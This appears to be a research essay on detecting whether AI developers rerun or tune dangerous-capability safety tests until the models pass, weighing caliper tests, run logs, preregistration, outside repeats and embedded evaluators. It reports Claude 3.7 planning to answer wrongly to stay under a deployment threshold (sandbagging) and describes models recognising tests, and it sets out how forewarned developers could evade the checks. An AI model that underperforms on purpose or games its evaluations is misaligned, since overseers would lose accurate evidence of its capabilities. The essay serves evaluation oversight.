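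These reports came out before STREAM existed, and three documents from one season can't represent the whole industry. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. But the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving their results, and that parts of Anthropic's much longer card did the same.

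Anthropic's later cards give some run counts, such as 30 attempts at each autonomy test and an average over ten runs for the software problems. These counts are useful, but they only cover repetition within a published result. According to the cards, Anthropic also refined its prompts repeatedly by studying where the model had failed, but the cards don't give the number of rounds, the score after each one or the reason for stopping. Those details would distinguish a serious effort to find the model's limits from one that ended while the score was still comfortably low.

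McCaslin and colleagues complain that many reports don't explain how test results informed the developer's judgment of risk. This gap is harder to fix. Anthropic's published thresholds partly address it, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to state how the results would combine, for example which set of scores would have led to a higher risk rating.

Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. Anthropic's cards contain a sort of general answer to the criticism. Its tests mostly involve short, well-defined tasks, and the company doubts that any fixed score on them can show whether a model could do a researcher's job for weeks at a time, so it expects to rely more on expert judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that each developer publish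 in advance a non-binding list of results that would suggest a higher level of risk than it expects. The developer could revise the list later, but readers would at least know which scores it had reason to care about before it saw the results.

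## Could the check reveal reruns or tuning of AI safety tests?

As of late November 2026, no published study appears to have looked for bunching in AI safety scores. The closest research concerns ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' capabilities from their scores on many benchmarks. It compares the estimates from benchmarks that AI companies report publicly with those from benchmarks they don't. If companies tuned their models to the benchmarks they report, or reported only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper used random reshuffling to estimate how large a difference chance could produce, and found no statistically significant evidence of either practice. The comparison doesn't involve a threshold, so it couldn't show whether anyone had stopped testing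 after reaching one.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of tuning in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The researchers ran these models with many plausible prompts and found that most of the published scores were above the median for those prompts. The paper compares this to p-hacking, but adds that a developer may have reported the prompt that worked best with no intention to mislead. Comparing published scores with the median would also work for a rule-out test, where a published score below the median would be the worrying sign.

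### Rerunning a test until it passes

Consider again the invented rule-out test with 100 tasks and a bar of 50, and a model whose true success rate is 52%. If the tasks are independent, one run will score under 50 about 31% of the time. The chance that at least one of five independent runs does so is

$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%.$$

Suppose the developer does a stop-at-first-pass search. It reports the first score under 50, or the fifth score if none of the five is low enough. A score of 49 ends the search whenever it appears, so the developer can report it from any of the five runs. It reports a score of 50 only if the first four runs have all failed to get under the bar and the fifth comes out at exactly 50. With $q = 0.69$ as the chance that a run scores 50 or more, the ratio of reported 49s to reported 50s is

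$$\frac{\Pr(49)\,(1+q+q^2+q^3+q^4)}{\Pr(50)\,q^4} \approx 11.$$

With single runs, the ratio would be 0.9. The developer could instead do a best-of-several search, running the test five times and reporting the lowest score. This gives the same 84% chance of passing, but the distribution looks quite different:

| Reported score | Single run | Stop at first pass | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
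| 48 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 49 | 6.6% | 18.1% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 7.3% | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 51 | 7.8% | 1.8% | 4.4% |

The last column rises steadily as scores fall, with no jump between 50 and 49. An analyst looking for a jump there would have no reason to suspect this developer, although it passes just as often as the one that stops early.

The result for stop-at-first-pass search doesn't depend on every model having a success rate of 52%. If models' true rates were spread evenly over a wide range around the bar, 49s would still outnumber 50s by almost 10 to 1. Honest testing by other developers would shrink the jump. If only a quarter of developers used this search, about 62% of the results at 49 or 50 would be 49s.

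### Runs that resemble one another

In practice, runs on the same tasks are correlated, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, always fails 36 and has an even chance on each of the other 24. Its average score is still 52, but only the results on those 24 tasks can change from run to run, so the standard deviation of the score falls from 5 points to 2.4.

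A single run now passes 15% of the time, and at least one of five runs passes 57% of the time, down from 84%. Repeating the test and stopping at the first pass produces about 5 scores of 49 for every score of 50, compared with 0.7 for single runs.

When runs are correlated, rerunning helps the developer less, but the passing scores are closer to the threshold. About 79% of them are 48 or 49, compared with 40% when every task was equally uncertain. An analyst who counts results in a narrow band would therefore miss fewer of those that passed only after a rerun. Reporting the lowest of five runs still produces no jump at the threshold, though the average reported score rises from about 46 to 49.

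If the model gives identical answers every time, rerunning the test won't change the score, so the developer would have to change something else, such as the prompt. Small changes of wording could leave a pile-up just under the bar, as in Simonsohn's slow p-hacking. Removing a software tool could take the score from 60 to 35 in one step, as in fast p-hacking.

### How many results an analyst would need

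The caliper test gives a rough idea of how much data is necessary. Suppose the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting an excess on the favourable side, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true share of favourable results in the band is $p$, the usual approximation for the number of results needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

The analyst would need about 105 results inside the band if $p = 62\%$, and about 23 if $p = 75\%$. The whole collection would have to be larger. If only one developer in ten searched, the favourable share at 49 and 50 would be about 55%, and the analyst would need more than 600 results inside the band.

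Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 contain ten results within 10% of their thresholds, five on each side. With ten results, the test can reject an even split only if at least nine are favourable. That would happen 24% of the time if the true favourable share were 75%, and 6% of the time if it were 62%. The even split is therefore almost no evidence that nobody searched for favourable results.

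At five such results per card, an analyst would need about 21 cards to reach 105 results and five to reach 23. These counts are optimistic because the formula treats results as independent. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 took many of the same tests, and a prompt or grading fault that lowered one model's score may have lowered the other's too.

### Pooling unlike tests

The obvious way to get enough results would be to pool them from many tests and developers. The analyst would first have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting the bar from each score and dividing by the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 5 points, a score of 49 against a bar of 50 is 0.2 standard deviations below the bar. Developers don't always report the run-to-run variation needed for this calculation.

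The bars also differ in importance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that evaluations vary widely in how strong their evidence is. A developer may gain nothing from narrowly passing a quick multiple-choice test but could delay expensive safeguards by narrowly passing a trial with human participants. Pooling results from both kinds of test would dilute any effect of incentives. And if the analyst found an excess of narrow passes across the industry, it wouldn't identify the developer responsible.

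For reports without published bars, an analyst might use human expert performance as a shared threshold, but this is of little use if models have already passed it or taken a different test. Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, at least in chemistry and biology. When they added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The expert score for one of these tests also came from a harder version than the model had taken.

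Coarse scores can create an excess without any searching. On a ten-task test with a bar of five, a model with a true success rate of 30% will score 4 almost twice as often as 5, so 66% of the results next to the bar will be on the favourable side. This imbalance is larger than the 62% in the power calculation. The analyst could allow for the slope of the distribution, but scores of 0 to 10 provide few points from which to estimate it.

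Rapid progress makes near misses rare. If each new model scores 20 points higher than the last on a 100-point test, at most one release will score between 45 and 54, and in about half of such series none will. The developer may then retire the test, in which case waiting longer won't add more results.

When New York changed its graduation rules, the pile-up moved too, which helped researchers show that the scoring scale hadn't caused it. A moving pile-up is harder to interpret in AI safety tests because developers set many of their own bars. They could have tuned their scores to a new bar or set the bar to fit scores they already had. A developer that gets 47 in a trial run and then sets the bar at 50 doesn't need to rerun the test to stay under it. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know when the developer set the bar and which scores it had seen by then.

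### Low scores without a pile-up

Weak elicitation can keep a model under the threshold without causing bunching, just as New York teachers could have added three points to every exam without creating a break in the distribution of scores. If the threshold is 50 and poor prompts lower every score by ten points, a model that could have scored 58 gets 48 and passes. The histogram around 50 still looks the same as before if the models' abilities are spread fairly evenly.

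*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models in this way, and that they publish too little for outsiders to judge by how much. With so little published, it is also hard to test from the scores whether they underestimate their models at all. A developer can also get low scores by testing the model only with its safeguards switched on. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this makes a model look less dangerous than it may be if users later get around the safeguards.

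The model itself could also lower the score. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of Claude 3.7's written reasoning during a test whose materials stated that high performance in biology would prevent deployment. The reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers to avoid exceeding a 50% threshold, but Claude then reconsidered and submitted correct answers.

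A model that followed such a plan could score just under the threshold even if its developer ran the test once and reported the result honestly. A bunching check might detect the pattern, but the analyst could easily blame the developer instead of the model. Repeating the test might not help, since the model could recognise the repeat as a test, much as Volkswagen's software detected each official emissions test. This problem is growing across safety testing because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out, AI models are getting better at recognising tests.

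### Developers who know about the check

Economists could examine old journal articles whose authors had not expected anyone to count their z-statistics. If analysts announced a plan to count scores near the bar, AI developers would be forewarned and could easily avoid the check. In the example with a true success rate of 52%, a single run scores below 45 about 7% of the time. A developer that repeated the test until it scored below 45 would succeed within 20 runs about 75% of the time. It could then report a result that clears the bar by a comfortable margin and adds nothing to the narrow band around 50.

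This developer might create a jump at 45, but an analyst would have no particular reason to look there, and different developers could choose different margins. A developer that reported the lowest of a fixed number of runs, or weakened the elicitation, would create no jump.

Companies have adapted to tests in this way before. Kovařík and his co-authors mention smartphones with software that boosts performance during common benchmarks. They also describe printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update. The makers had timed the change for several months later, which reduced the chance of detection. AI developers may behave better than these companies, and the existence of a check could deter some reruns. But once developers know about the check, a smooth histogram would be even weaker evidence of honest testing than it is now.

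### A record of every run

A complete run log would reveal reruns much more directly than a bunching check. It would list every run of a test, including failed and abandoned ones, with the time, model version, prompt, tools and score. If a developer had scored 53, 51, 56 and 50 before reporting 49, a reader could see this from five lines of the log. The reader wouldn't need a hundred results near the threshold or any assumption about how honest scores should be distributed. The log would show a best-of-several search just as clearly.

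*RIDAR* (2026), which proposes a system for checking the work of AI research agents, includes questions that an auditor could ask about such a record. These include whether an earlier version had completed results that are missing from the final report, and whether someone changed a test after an unfavourable result in a way that favoured the outcome instead of correcting a demonstrated error. The second question matters because many reruns are legitimate. For example, if a server crashes halfway through a test, the developer should rerun it whether the run was heading for a good or a bad score. A log would let an auditor check whether the developer treated both cases alike.

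Developers are also likely to use AI agents to run some of these tests, and an agent can work through many set-ups quickly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a way to check whether automated research systems select results after seeing the test scores. The method tests whether a system persistently chooses candidates with inflated test scores even when other evidence contradicts those scores. An auditor could try the same check on a developer's automated testing software, to see whether it discards runs with unwelcome results before any employee sees them.

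A log's main weakness is that the developer keeps it. An employee could try a test informally on another machine and start the official record only once the score looked good. An outside body could prevent this by holding the answers and grading the test, so that nobody can get a score without leaving a record. This is easier for a fixed set of questions than for long tasks where the model's environment shows whether it succeeded.

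The volume of material could also be a problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Counting reruns should be far easier because it requires only the list of runs and scores, but judging whether a developer made a serious effort at elicitation would require reading at least some of the transcripts.

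### Plans fixed in advance

A log shows how many times a developer ran a test, but not how many runs the developer had planned. If the developer registered a plan before testing, readers could tell five planned runs from one planned run followed by four reruns. The plan would need to cover at least the model version, the prompts and tools, the number of runs, the decision threshold and how the developer will combine the scores.

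The last of these makes a large difference. Here are the chances that the model with a 52% success rate passes under several rules, with independent tasks and runs:

| Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One run must score under 50 | 31% |
| Any one of five runs must score under 50 | 84% |
| The average of ten runs must be under 50 | 10% |
| All five of five runs must score under 50 | 0.3% |

Averaging doesn't remove the incentive to start again. A developer that could secretly repeat the whole ten-run procedure up to five times would still pass about 40% of the time, but it would need as many as 50 runs and would have to keep each failed batch out of the record. The strictest rule would also fail many models that are safely below the bar on average.

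Elicitation is harder to plan because testers are supposed to learn from the model's failures and try something better, but a plan can still set a rule for when to stop. For example, the developer could promise to continue until three attempts in a row to improve its prompts or tools had failed to raise the score. The decision to stop would then depend on whether the score was still rising, rather than whether it was below the threshold.

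In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. This is useful because a developer with two days left before a launch has little time for further elicitation, even if it had planned to do more.

### Repeat tests by outsiders

Repeat tests can expose lucky AI scores just as they can expose lucky fuel-economy ratings. In the rerun example, developers who stop at the first passing run report an average score of about 47.6, while a single repeat of each test would average 52. If every developer did this, an analyst would need about 15 repeated tests for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If they all reported the lowest of five runs instead, about nine would be enough, even though their scores would show no jump at the bar.

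The outsider must repeat failed tests as well as passed ones. An honest single run that scores under 50 by luck will also tend to score higher when repeated. Someone who repeated only the passes could mistake this ordinary increase for evidence of searching.

If only a quarter of developers searched, the number of repeats needed would rise to about 250, although running each repeat ten times would roughly halve that. This would still be easier to meet than the caliper test's requirement of 105 results, which must all lie next to the bar. For a single model, a gap of a few points wouldn't prove that the developer had rerun anything. But the repeat would give a better estimate of what the model can do, which is more urgent for anyone deciding whether to release it.

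Repeating a test with the developer's own set-up is a good way to check for luck, but it may reproduce weak elicitation. To check elicitation, an outside tester needs enough time and access to try better prompts, tools or training. In Gujarat, the back-checkers only had to visit the same chimney with their own equipment, but a tester of an unreleased AI model needs the developer to provide the model and often the computing power.

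Outside testers have often had much less to work with. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some got days instead of weeks for testing. Many shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. METR (2026) had fairly good access for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's software for running the model. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

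In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. A review like this can find gaps in the developer's reasoning, but unless the reviewer sees the full run history or repeats the tests, they could accept a lucky score as sound evidence.

Pooling would also be easier if a single outside organisation tested models at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The exercise covered AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, not scores on rule-out tests. But if one organisation ran the same rule-out tests at all four companies under the same plan, the results would be comparable and no developer could choose which runs to report.

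### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has gone further so far. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but model architecture and customer data are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

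That access should be enough for METR to look for discarded runs, if it chooses to. Anthropic's arrangement for biological risks, where rule-out tests have mattered most, is more limited. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, but has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

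On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and safeguards during training and internal use. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study by six staff of whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. None of these assessments primarily checks whether OpenAI reran or tuned tests of dangerous abilities.

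Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest thing to an inspection of run logs. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review selected internal alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. But OpenAI chooses what they see, and a selection of transcripts can't show that no other runs took place. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

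Conversations with staff could fill some of the gaps in a log, since an engineer may remember that the reported score came from the fourth attempt. But Apollo can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that OpenAI must approve the employees they talk to. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

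These arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September in which six companies agreed to use external auditors. Illinois has made audits compulsory for the largest developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, but Tam, in *United States*, dates the first annual compliance audits to 2028. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes them as audits of safety practices. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its written testing procedure without running any test again, so how much the law helps detect reruns will depend on whether auditors ask for complete records.

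California now regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, set rules for anyone who audits an AI developer's compliance with state law. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Mandatory registration was due to begin in 2029, but Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to move some deadlines up by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside AI companies.
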